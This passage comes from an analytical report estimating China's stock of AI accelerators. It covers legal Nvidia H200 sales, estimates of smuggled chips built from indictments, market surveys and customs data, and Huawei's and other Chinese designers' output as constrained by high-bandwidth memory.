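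The number could also be a count of licensed chips. BIS had licensed at most about 655,000 H200s by May, and subtracting the 30,000 to 60,000 delivered to the mainland leaves about 600,000. Reuters' sources may have described chips that companies had permission to send to Hong Kong as if they were already there. This would fit Nvidia's revenue, but it would mean Reuters was wrong to say the chips were stored in the city. The close match with the licence figures is weak evidence, since Nvidia's old inventory matches the number just as well.

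Some of the chips might have come from sales that Nvidia recorded elsewhere, which might not appear in the $2.4 billion. Chinese companies with licences could buy through intermediaries, and traders could have brought in H200s first sold in other countries. But these sales would have to be enormous to reach 600,000, and traders without licences would have little reason to wait for Beijing's formal approval.

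Of these explanations, a count of licences seems the most likely, because it does not require half a million expensive chips to be missing from Nvidia's Chinese sales, but this is still a guess. Subtracting the mainland deliveries from the 89,000 H200s implied by Nvidia's revenue gives a more defensible estimate of 30,000 to 60,000 that Chinese companies had paid for but not brought to the mainland. The number could be far lower if H20s made up much of that revenue.

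The H200s in Hong Kong count as offshore compute if their owners install them there, and as part of the mainland stock only if they cross the border.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Her statement that shipments had stopped is much stronger evidence of a halt than the forecast, which would have been weak evidence alone. In August, Nvidia had also assumed no Chinese data-centre computing revenue for the coming quarter, but it then earned $2.4 billion of such revenue that quarter.

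The halt probably changed deliveries less than the headlines suggested. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that China had already been refusing most H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The mainland total could still rise without new shipments from Nvidia if Beijing let in the chips already in Hong Kong.

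It is unclear how long the halt will last. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales as chief executive, resigned earlier in November, but the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, FT reports* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that he had restarted the shipments, and Washington was still tightening its controls.

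Kress's statement covered only Hopper chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. The order's total list price was more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 per card. If Nvidia delivers them all, they will outnumber the H20s it sold to China by two to one.

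## Smuggled chips

Smuggling may have brought more computing power into China than all legal purchases of foreign chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled in through the end of 2025, compared with about 460,000 bought legally. The smuggling estimate is much less certain, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It covers accelerators in the mainland stock but not smuggled HBM, which ends up in Chinese-made chips.

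Nobody observes the whole flow of smuggled chips, but every one has to leave the legal supply chain outside China and then reach a user inside China. Epoch AI calls these steps diversion and resale, and estimates the total separately from each. Both estimates cover the same chips, so they should roughly agree, and adding them would count every chip twice.

### Counting from the export side

Epoch AI collected twelve alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, mostly from US indictments and press investigations, and left out attempts known to have failed. Taken at face value, the allegations total about 282,000 H100e, and two of the cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that.

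| Case | Chips | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Press comparison of imports with chips found on site |
| Ten smaller cases | about 28,000 | about 28,000 | Indictments and press interviews |
| Total (as published; rows are rounded) | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

The Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that redirected them to China. The servers that prosecutors specifically allege reached China, in April and May 2025, were worth only $510 million. But prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the company ordered for the defendants went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion did. To convert the chips to H100e, Epoch AI guesses that half of the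 80,000 were B200s, each equal to about 2.5 H100s. If all of them were H100s, the estimate for this case would fall from 141,000 to 80,000 H100e.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, but they could also be in storage or at a site that Nvidia missed. Epoch AI's estimate therefore ranges from none to all of them having reached China.

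The Megaspeed case is still open. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The two departments announced no charges against the company in their joint statement of 17 November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

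### Why the detection rate matters most

Some of these allegations may be wrong or exaggerated, and investigators certainly miss other smuggling. A simple correction for both is:

smuggled total = alleged total × share of allegations that are accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's central value for accuracy is 80%, with a 90% interval from 61% to 94%. Its central value for detection is 25%, with an interval from 10% to 80%, although a note in the same study puts the upper end at 60%. Holding accuracy at 80% gives these totals:

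| Detection rate | Calculation | Smuggled total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.10 | 2.26 million |
| 25% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 | 902,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.80 | 282,000 |

The same twelve cases give totals that differ by a factor of eight, depending on the detection rate. Accuracy has a much smaller effect. With detection fixed at 25%, raising accuracy from 61% to 94% increases the total from about 690,000 to 1.06 million.

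The evidence for 25% is thin. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects investigators to uncover a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals.

The rate may have been low in 2024. A single US export control officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australasia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Enforcement has since become more active. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, 17 defendants have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

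At 25% detection, the simple calculation gives about 900,000 H100e, but the median of Epoch AI's diversion model is about 530,000. Most of the difference comes from doubts about individual cases, which the model includes on top of the general 80%. Taking the middle of each range lowers Supermicro from 141,000 to 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed from 111,000 to 56,000. The list then totals about 190,000, and the same formula gives about 610,000. The rest of the gap probably comes from discounts on the smaller cases and from the shape of the distributions, since the median of many random draws can differ from a calculation that uses central values.

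The estimate of 610,000 depends heavily on how many of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. It would fall to about 430,000 if none did and rise to about 780,000 if all did. Each H100e on the list adds 3.2 H100e to the total (0.8 ÷ 0.25), so an error in a large case changes the total by more than three times as much.

A single detection rate also probably doesn't fit every case. A scheme worth billions involves more people and leaves more records than a sale of a few dozen chips, so it is probably easier to discover. If investigators find 80% of the volume in large schemes but only 10% of the rest, the same discounted cases would imply about 385,000 H100e in total.

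More cases from 2025 may become public, since the indictment came long after the Commerce Department put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary. Epoch AI's estimate may already include a newly revealed scheme as undetected smuggling. Adding the scheme to the list and still dividing by the 25% detection rate would inflate the total, so the detection rate should rise as well.

### Counting from the Chinese market

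The resale estimate starts from the number of vendors in China and the number of chips each one sells. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so vendors advertise and some talk to reporters. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024, following CNAS, and widens the range to 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave a number. It assumes that each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, when the US government had blocked the H20, it allows for much larger sellers, because the Financial Times reported that one had sold almost $400 million of chips. It then scales up the result, assuming that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and the rest go to companies that arrange their own imports.

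A rough estimate for 2024 might multiply 75 vendors by about 1,600 chips per vendor, using the geometric midpoint of each range. That gives 120,000 chips, or about 146,000 after dividing by 0.82.

But the total depends on average sales, and a few very large vendors raise the average well above the middle. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a few very large values, the same range implies an average of about 2,700 chips per vendor and a total of about 247,000. The assumption about the largest vendors' sales can alone change the estimated total by about 70%.

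CNAS also estimated how many chips were for sale on three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to all the listings gives 98,400 chips, in line with CNAS's figure of around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024.

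CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that the market exists. Some are probably fake, and several brokers may advertise the same chips. Large buyers probably negotiate directly with suppliers. Even a perfect count of vendors' stock would not show how many chips they sell in a year.

### Combining the two sides

The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion model gives a median of 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combines the two and gives diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities.

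The combined median is 660,000, although a weighted average of the two medians would be less than 615,000. It is higher because the model averages random draws from each side, and both sides have a few very high values. For example, averaging a draw of 400,000 with one of 2 million gives 1.2 million, and enough pairs like this raise the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, because the two draws are rarely extreme in the same direction.

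The narrower interval is fully justified only if the two models' errors are independent, but the models share some evidence. Five small cases appear on both lists. The Financial Times also reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion of chips into China while the H20 was blocked, and some of those chips may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The interval should therefore probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's claim that the total almost certainly exceeds 300,000 is stronger than its model supports, because the model gives about a 5% chance of a total below 290,000.

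### Disagreement about chip counts and chip types

CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2023) had guessed that hundreds of chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China in 2023, and gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. CNAS raised its estimate after several news organisations reported much larger deals.

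ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024, for a total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimates are higher for both years, partly because it counts more chips and partly because it assumes the chips are more powerful. The table shows the effect of each difference, using figures from Epoch AI's comparison.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI | Epoch AI ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
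| 2024: chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 1.24 |
| 2024: H100e per chip | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| 2024: total H100e | 103,000 | 159,000 | 1.54 |
| 2025: chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 1.30 |
| 2025: H100e per chip | 1.44 | 1.71 | 1.19 |
| 2025: total H100e | 312,000 | 480,000 | 1.54 |

Differences in chip counts and chip types contribute equally to the gap between the estimates for 2024, while chip counts contribute more for 2025. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes about 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a roughly even split between Blackwell chips and the older H100 generation, while ChinaTalk assumes fewer Blackwells.

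Epoch AI has the better evidence on which types of chips were smuggled in 2025. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most widely available model on the grey market, prosecutors allege that the Supermicro scheme was diverting B200s from April, and most of Megaspeed's missing chips appear to be Blackwells.

ChinaTalk's total also counts each of the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as one H100e, although by CNAS's own mix of chips they equal only about 103,000 H100e. Using CNAS's conversion would lower the total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

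The three estimates roughly agree, but this is weaker support than it looks because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. Epoch AI's diversion estimate depends least on the earlier work, but it relies on many of the same press investigations.

### Trade and procurement records

Customs data provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on indictments or interviews with smugglers. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared China's and Malaysia's records of their trade in servers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

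The $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e at the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, or about 140,000 at the higher grey-market prices that Epoch AI uses for the Financial Times' report. These rough estimates are between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median, a plausible share for one route.

But the gap does not show what was in the shipments. Tom's Hardware notes that customs codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Two countries' trade records can also differ for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. However, the comparison misses other routes and any servers that China's customs recorded as something else.

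The trade gap may also include chips from cases already on Epoch AI's list. Megaspeed's missing chips would have cost about $1.7 billion and were supposed to be in Malaysian data centres. If they went to China, which the trade data don't confirm, they would account for about half of the gap. The $3.2 billion can therefore be used to check the estimate of 660,000, but adding it to that estimate would risk counting the same chips twice.

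Procurement records are more specific about the chips but cover far fewer of them. C4ADS (2026), a report by a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the Supermicro case's average of about $31,000 per chip, those shipments would contain only around 430 chips.

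C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. The records show that restricted chips reach buyers in several cities, but they aren't enough to tell whether the national total is 290,000 H100e or 1.6 million. Universities buy far fewer chips than internet companies, and companies don't have to publish their purchases.

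A restricted chip in a recent contract may have been imported much earlier. The examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) include four A100s for a state research institute and a tender for two A800s. Both models were once legal to sell to China, so a reseller could have supplied them from old stock. Costello (2026) found restricted chips in a much larger set of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records, but those records have the same limitation.

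The best physical evidence of smuggled Blackwells is a server rack in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carries Bloomberg's report that a Chinese company had used a rack with 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the rack's manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the serial number to a customer in Malaysia. Megaspeed has links to the data centre that holds the rack, but Bloomberg has no evidence that it moved the rack there, as LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026) notes. The rack supports Epoch AI's assumption that Blackwells reach China, but a single rack of about 180 H100e gives almost no indication of how many do.

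Seizures are also small compared with the estimated flow. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs found 30 AI servers in October and 72 in June. If each server had eight chips, the total is about 800, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 smuggled in all of 2025. An investigation can detect chips long after they have arrived, so this does not mean that the detection rate is below 1%. Malaysian officials did not name the destination country of the servers seized in October.

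### Bringing the estimate forward to late 2026

Epoch AI's estimate ends in December 2025. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year, the total would reach about 1.1 million by the end of 2026. At half that rate, it would reach about 900,000.

The lower figure seems more likely. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and investigators have disrupted several other large operations. Prices also suggest that supply has tightened. CNAS found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. By October 2026, the asking price for H200 servers on the mainland had roughly tripled in a year. But high prices also make smuggling more profitable, and the Malaysian seizures suggest that it continued.

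About 900,000 H100e is therefore a reasonable central guess for late 2026, uncertain by at least a factor of two in either direction. After new US rules took effect on 19 November, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, but this came too late to change the 2026 total much.

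## Chips made by Huawei and other Chinese designers

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers had supplied about 904,000 H100e of accelerators by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 560,000 to 1.1 million. That is about as much as its estimates for legally purchased and smuggled chips combined. Huawei supplied about 701,000 H100e of the domestic total. Chinese designers may add about as much again in 2026, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei alone will produce 880,000 H100e.

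Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it sells, so the revenue method used for Nvidia does not work well. Researchers instead estimate how many chips Huawei could have made from the parts available to it.

### The scarcest part sets the output

An accelerator needs logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and memory. It also needs packaging, the step that mounts the dies and memory side by side and wires them together. The number of finished chips is roughly:

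finished chips = the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity), minus the packages that fail

A 910C contains two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. If Huawei had two million good dies and four million HBM stacks, it would have enough memory for only 500,000 910Cs, and half the dies would be left over. If a fifth of the packages failed, it would finish 400,000.

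Memory seems to have been the scarcest part since 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei had enough dies for 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 but would make only 805,000 because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 800,000. Both analyses cover packaging in less detail, partly because China has a large and experienced packaging industry. Epoch AI notes that its forecasts are upper limits if packaging or logic turns out to be scarcer than memory.

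### Where the logic dies came from

Chipmakers print many dies on a silicon wafer, and yield is the share of them that work. Defects fall roughly at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137 mm² phone chip has a 70% yield, while an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would have a yield of only 12%.

The same formula gives a yield of about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the 910C and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the newer Ascend 950. A standard wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller ones, so it would produce about 14 good dies for the 910C or 50 for the 950. These figures are illustrative, and actual yields may be higher because makers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. But the figures show why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, even though each chip has only about two-thirds of the 910C's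 8-bit speed.

Huawei avoided most of this problem in 2024 and 2025 by getting its dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through a shell company, Sophgo, in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies.

Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the two years' shipments contained about two million dies, and making them required about 2.5 million if 20% were lost in packaging. The TSMC dies alone could have met that need, so Huawei's output in those years is weak evidence of how many dies China can make for itself.

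SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is the main domestic supplier. Patel and colleagues estimate its capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Even at 14 good dies per wafer, making a million 910Cs a year would take about 15,000 wafers a month, a third of the 2025 capacity. Patel and colleagues therefore reject an earlier reported figure of 200,000 Ascends as far too low.

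The same rough method suggests that making the 1.5 million Ascends Epoch AI forecasts for 2026 would take about 11,000 wafers a month, less than a fifth of SMIC's advanced capacity. This is reassuring only if N+3, the newest SMIC process and the one used for the 950, works about as well as the old one. The capacity figure also combines N+3 with older lines. Tom's Hardware treats SMIC as the constraint on orders for the 950PR, the first version of the chip. Memory is the better-documented limit, but a poor yield on N+3 could also reduce output.

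### How much of the HBM stockpile was left

On 2 December 2024, the US announced controls on HBM exports to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They put Samsung's direct deliveries at 11.4 million stacks and the total from all suppliers at 13 million.

Patel and colleagues say that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which is simply 13 million divided by eight. This assumes that Huawei got every stack, used none for other chips and lost none in packaging. Epoch AI drops all three assumptions to estimate what Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

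| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Bought by Chinese companies before the controls | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share (80%) | 10.4 million |
| In 300,000 finished 910Bs, at four stacks each | 1.2 million |
| In 610,000 finished 910Cs, at eight stacks each | 4.9 million |
| Used in total, including a 20% loss in packaging | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

After packaging losses, 2.8 million HBM stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000, for a total of 430,000, because it thinks smuggled HBM met some of the demand in 2025 and left more of the stockpile for 2026.

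The remainder is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in either can change it a lot. The stockpile would be enough for 150,000 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei's share was 70%, and 410,000 if it was 90%. Changing the packaging yield from 80% to 70% or 90% has the same effect.

There is also some doubt about what the 13 million stacks represent. Epoch AI treats them as a stockpile built up in late 2024 and subtracts only the memory used in chips made from then on, while Patel and colleagues describe them as what China had procured. At least some of Samsung's deliveries came before the last-minute rush. Patel and colleagues' shipment figures for 2024 and 2025 include about 400,000 more Ascends than Epoch AI counts, probably mostly 910Bs from earlier in 2024. If those chips also used memory from the 13 million stacks, Huawei would have started 2026 with only about 800,000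 stacks, enough for 80,000 910Cs. This would fit Patel and colleagues' forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM around the end of 2025.

The estimate of smuggled HBM is even less certain. Analysts suspect two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, of diverting HBM to China. Epoch AI treats the unusual part of their monthly revenue as revenue from smuggled HBM, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues think this channel closed after they exposed it in 2025, although others may exist.

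The assumed price of $15 per gigabyte is a particular problem. In The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), Reuters' sources say that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. At $30 per gigabyte, the distributors' revenue would correspond to half as much memory.

### Epoch AI's sum for 2026

In 2026 Huawei has had to use several kinds of memory, and Epoch AI matches each source to the chip that can use it. The chip counts below are Epoch AI's median estimates. The H100e figures are those counts multiplied by about 0.5 for the 950 and 0.79 for the 910C, which reproduces Epoch AI's total.

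| Source of memory | Chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| HBM left from the stockpile | 910C | 280,000 | 221,000 |
| Stockpile saved by smuggled HBM in 2025 | 910C | 150,000 | 119,000 |
| HBM made in China | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

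Huawei's unit count nearly doubles from 2025, but its H100e output rises by only about 60% because the 950 is slower than the 910C. The total is less than 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Chips with foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled, still account for more than 40% of Huawei's H100e, while those with Chinese HBM account for only about 14%.

The largest row is Huawei's 950PR, which may not use HBM. Huawei describes the chip's memory as its own type of HBM and has not said who makes it. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the low-power memory used in phones and laptops, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM.

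The amount of memory needed supports Epoch AI's view. Huawei's target of 750,000 950PR chips, at 128 gigabytes each, would require 96 million gigabytes, about four times as much as the Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's estimate for the 950DT. If the 950PR used Chinese HBM, Huawei could make only a fraction of its target.

The 950PR uses cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half the 910C's, so Huawei sells it mainly for processing prompts. It makes up half of the 2026 chips but provides less than a third of their total memory bandwidth. The 950DT has the same logic dies but faster memory, which makes it more suitable for training and generating answers.

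Chinese HBM comes mainly from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, with a small amount from XMC. CXMT has plenty of wafers, processing over 250,000 a month for ordinary memory, but it lacks the equipment and experience to turn enough of them into HBM, which requires drilling tiny vertical connections through each layer and stacking the layers without damage. SemiAnalysis expects wafers going to HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026.

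The estimate depends heavily on how researchers read that forecast. Thirty thousand wafers in every month of 2026 would be 360,000 for the year. But if production climbs steadily and each wafer takes five months to reach a finished accelerator, only about 100,000 wafers do so in 2026. Epoch AI says these two adjustments reduce its estimate for Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Without them, the 240,000 950DTs would be close to a million. Much of that extra output should appear in 2027 if CXMT keeps to schedule.

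### Why the forecasts differ

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make about 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's median estimate is five times that, even though both groups think memory is the bottleneck and Huawei has enough dies. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM.

They also roughly agree on the number of chips with Chinese HBM, though partly by coincidence, because they count different chips. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while Epoch AI expects 240,000 950DTs. A 950DT needs only four stacks and has less computing power than a 910C. Epoch AI's chips therefore add up to 121,000 H100e, compared with at least 200,000 for Patel and colleagues' chips.

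Most of the gap of 1.2 million chips comes from the 750,000 950PRs, which use low-power memory. Patel and colleagues left such chips out because they thought this memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Another 430,000 comes from the 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can still build from old stock. Smuggled HBM in 2026 adds 80,000, and Epoch AI's slightly lower figure for Chinese HBM subtracts 60,000.

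The 950PR has since gone into production, so the older forecast is too low as a count of all Ascend chips. It is still a useful estimate of how many HBM-equipped chips China could make without foreign memory.

Epoch AI's figure has a different weakness because it takes its 750,000 950PRs from Huawei's production target, as reported by Tom's Hardware, rather than from a count of deliveries. Huawei sent customers samples in January and planned full-scale shipments for the second half of the year. Demand was strong, with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all seeking chips after DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). But if Huawei makes only 500,000 950PRs, the total for 2026 falls to 1.25 million chips and about 750,000 H100e.

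The figure of 750,000 also appears as Huawei's entire capacity for 2026 in a statement attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It is probably the 950PR target with the model name left out, because a total of 750,000 would mean that Huawei made fewer chips than in 2025, despite a new product and continuing sales of the 910C. If so, adding the two figures would count the same chips twice.

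Another published plan looks close to Epoch AI's total but has a different mix of chips. TrendForce, citing EE Times China, reports that Huawei plans to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, double its 2025 output, and 1.6 million Ascends in all. Doubling implies 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of what Patel and colleagues counted. Making 170,000 more 910Cs than Epoch AI estimates would also require about 1.7 million more HBM stacks. The 1.6 million might refer to dies, since 600,000 910Cs alone contain 1.2 million dies. The plan is therefore weak support for Epoch AI's estimate. A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million is also weak support, because it too describes an expectation.

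Huawei's expected revenue provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. At the start of the year, a 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan ($9,000) and a 910C about 90,000 yuan ($13,500), according to The Standard. At those prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in about $12.6 billion, more than the revenue Huawei expected. The 320,000 950DTs would add $12 billion at the latest price of 250,000 yuan ($37,500) each.

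Huawei's forecast fits about 1.2 million chips better than 1.5 million, unless large customers get big discounts or most of the 950DT revenue arrives in 2027. The later revenue is plausible because Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter. TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) reports an earlier start on Huawei's own cloud, but production would still cover only a few months of the year.

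Prices and Huawei's statements suggest that the company is selling all it can make. By September, the price of the 950PR had risen to over 80,000 yuan and that of the 910C to over 110,000. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans a single installation of 160,000 950DTs, equal to half of Epoch AI's estimate for that chip.

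ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that it outsells Nvidia in China. The claim does not help choose between the forecasts, because Nvidia had delivered so few accelerators there by September that Huawei could have passed it with far fewer than a million chips.

A reasonable estimate of Huawei's 2026 output seems to be 1.2 to 1.5 million chips, or about 700,000 to 880,000 H100e. The lower end assumes that the old stockpile was nearly empty and that no newly smuggled HBM was used in the 950DT.

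### The other Chinese designers

By ChinaTalk's count, nine smaller designers have together shipped about 1.2 million chips, almost as many as Huawei's 1.25 million. But their chips are much slower on average, so they add up to only 204,000 H100e.

| Designer | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
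| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,030 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 | 0.17 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | 0.15 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 | 0.24 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,304 | 0.19 |
| Total | about 1.2 million | about 204,000 | 0.17 |

Cambricon ranks third by number of chips but second by computing power, because its chips are relatively fast. T-Head ranks first on both measures, but its estimated computing power depends heavily on the rate used to convert its chips to H100e. If its average chip were worth 0.25 H100e instead of 0.15, T-Head's total would rise by 47,000 H100e, which is more than Cambricon's total.

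Some of the smaller counts, those for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame, stop around June 2025, so they omit sales from at least the second half of that year. ChinaTalk also excludes a few companies, such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, that have each shipped at least 10,000 chips with no public specifications. At 0.17 H100e per chip, 10,000 chips would add only 1,700 H100e.

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025. If ChinaTalk's figure of 170,000 for all the chips Cambricon has ever shipped is right, over four-fifths of them shipped in 2025. The two figures are compatible, but they suggest that a count from even a year earlier would have missed most of these chips.

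Iluvatar has also grown quickly. One of Reuters' sources says the company has doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, nearly twice as many as it had shipped to all customers by mid-2025. At the old conversion rate, these chips would add about 18,000 H100e.

The other designers face the same memory shortage as Huawei. Epoch AI assumes they get a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026. Its figures for Huawei imply that this share is around seven million gigabytes, enough for about 70,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each or 105,000 with 64. Iluvatar's deliveries to ByteDance alone could use up most of it. The rest of the industry must depend on old stock, grey-market HBM or cheaper types of memory. MetaX, Iluvatar and Cambricon have all raised prices, which is consistent with a shortage.

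Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, close to the 78% in ChinaTalk's count. If Huawei's share is still 80% and it makes 880,000 H100e in 2026, other Chinese designers would add 220,000, more than they supplied in all previous years combined. Given the HBM shortage, 100,000 to 220,000 seems a better estimate of what they will add.

Adding both ranges to ChinaTalk's 904,000 gives about 1.7 to 2 million H100e of Chinese-made chips by the end of 2026. This is a range of central guesses, so the true value could easily lie outside it. It also counts chips when they are produced, and some of those finished in the last months of the year will not be installed by December.

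### Whether linking more chips makes up for weaker ones

These totals treat two half-speed chips as equal to one full-speed chip. For many workloads they aren't equivalent, because splitting a model over more chips requires more communication between them. Huawei addresses this by connecting its chips so closely that they behave more like one machine. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman in September 2025, argues in Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* that this lets the company compete with Nvidia on whole systems.

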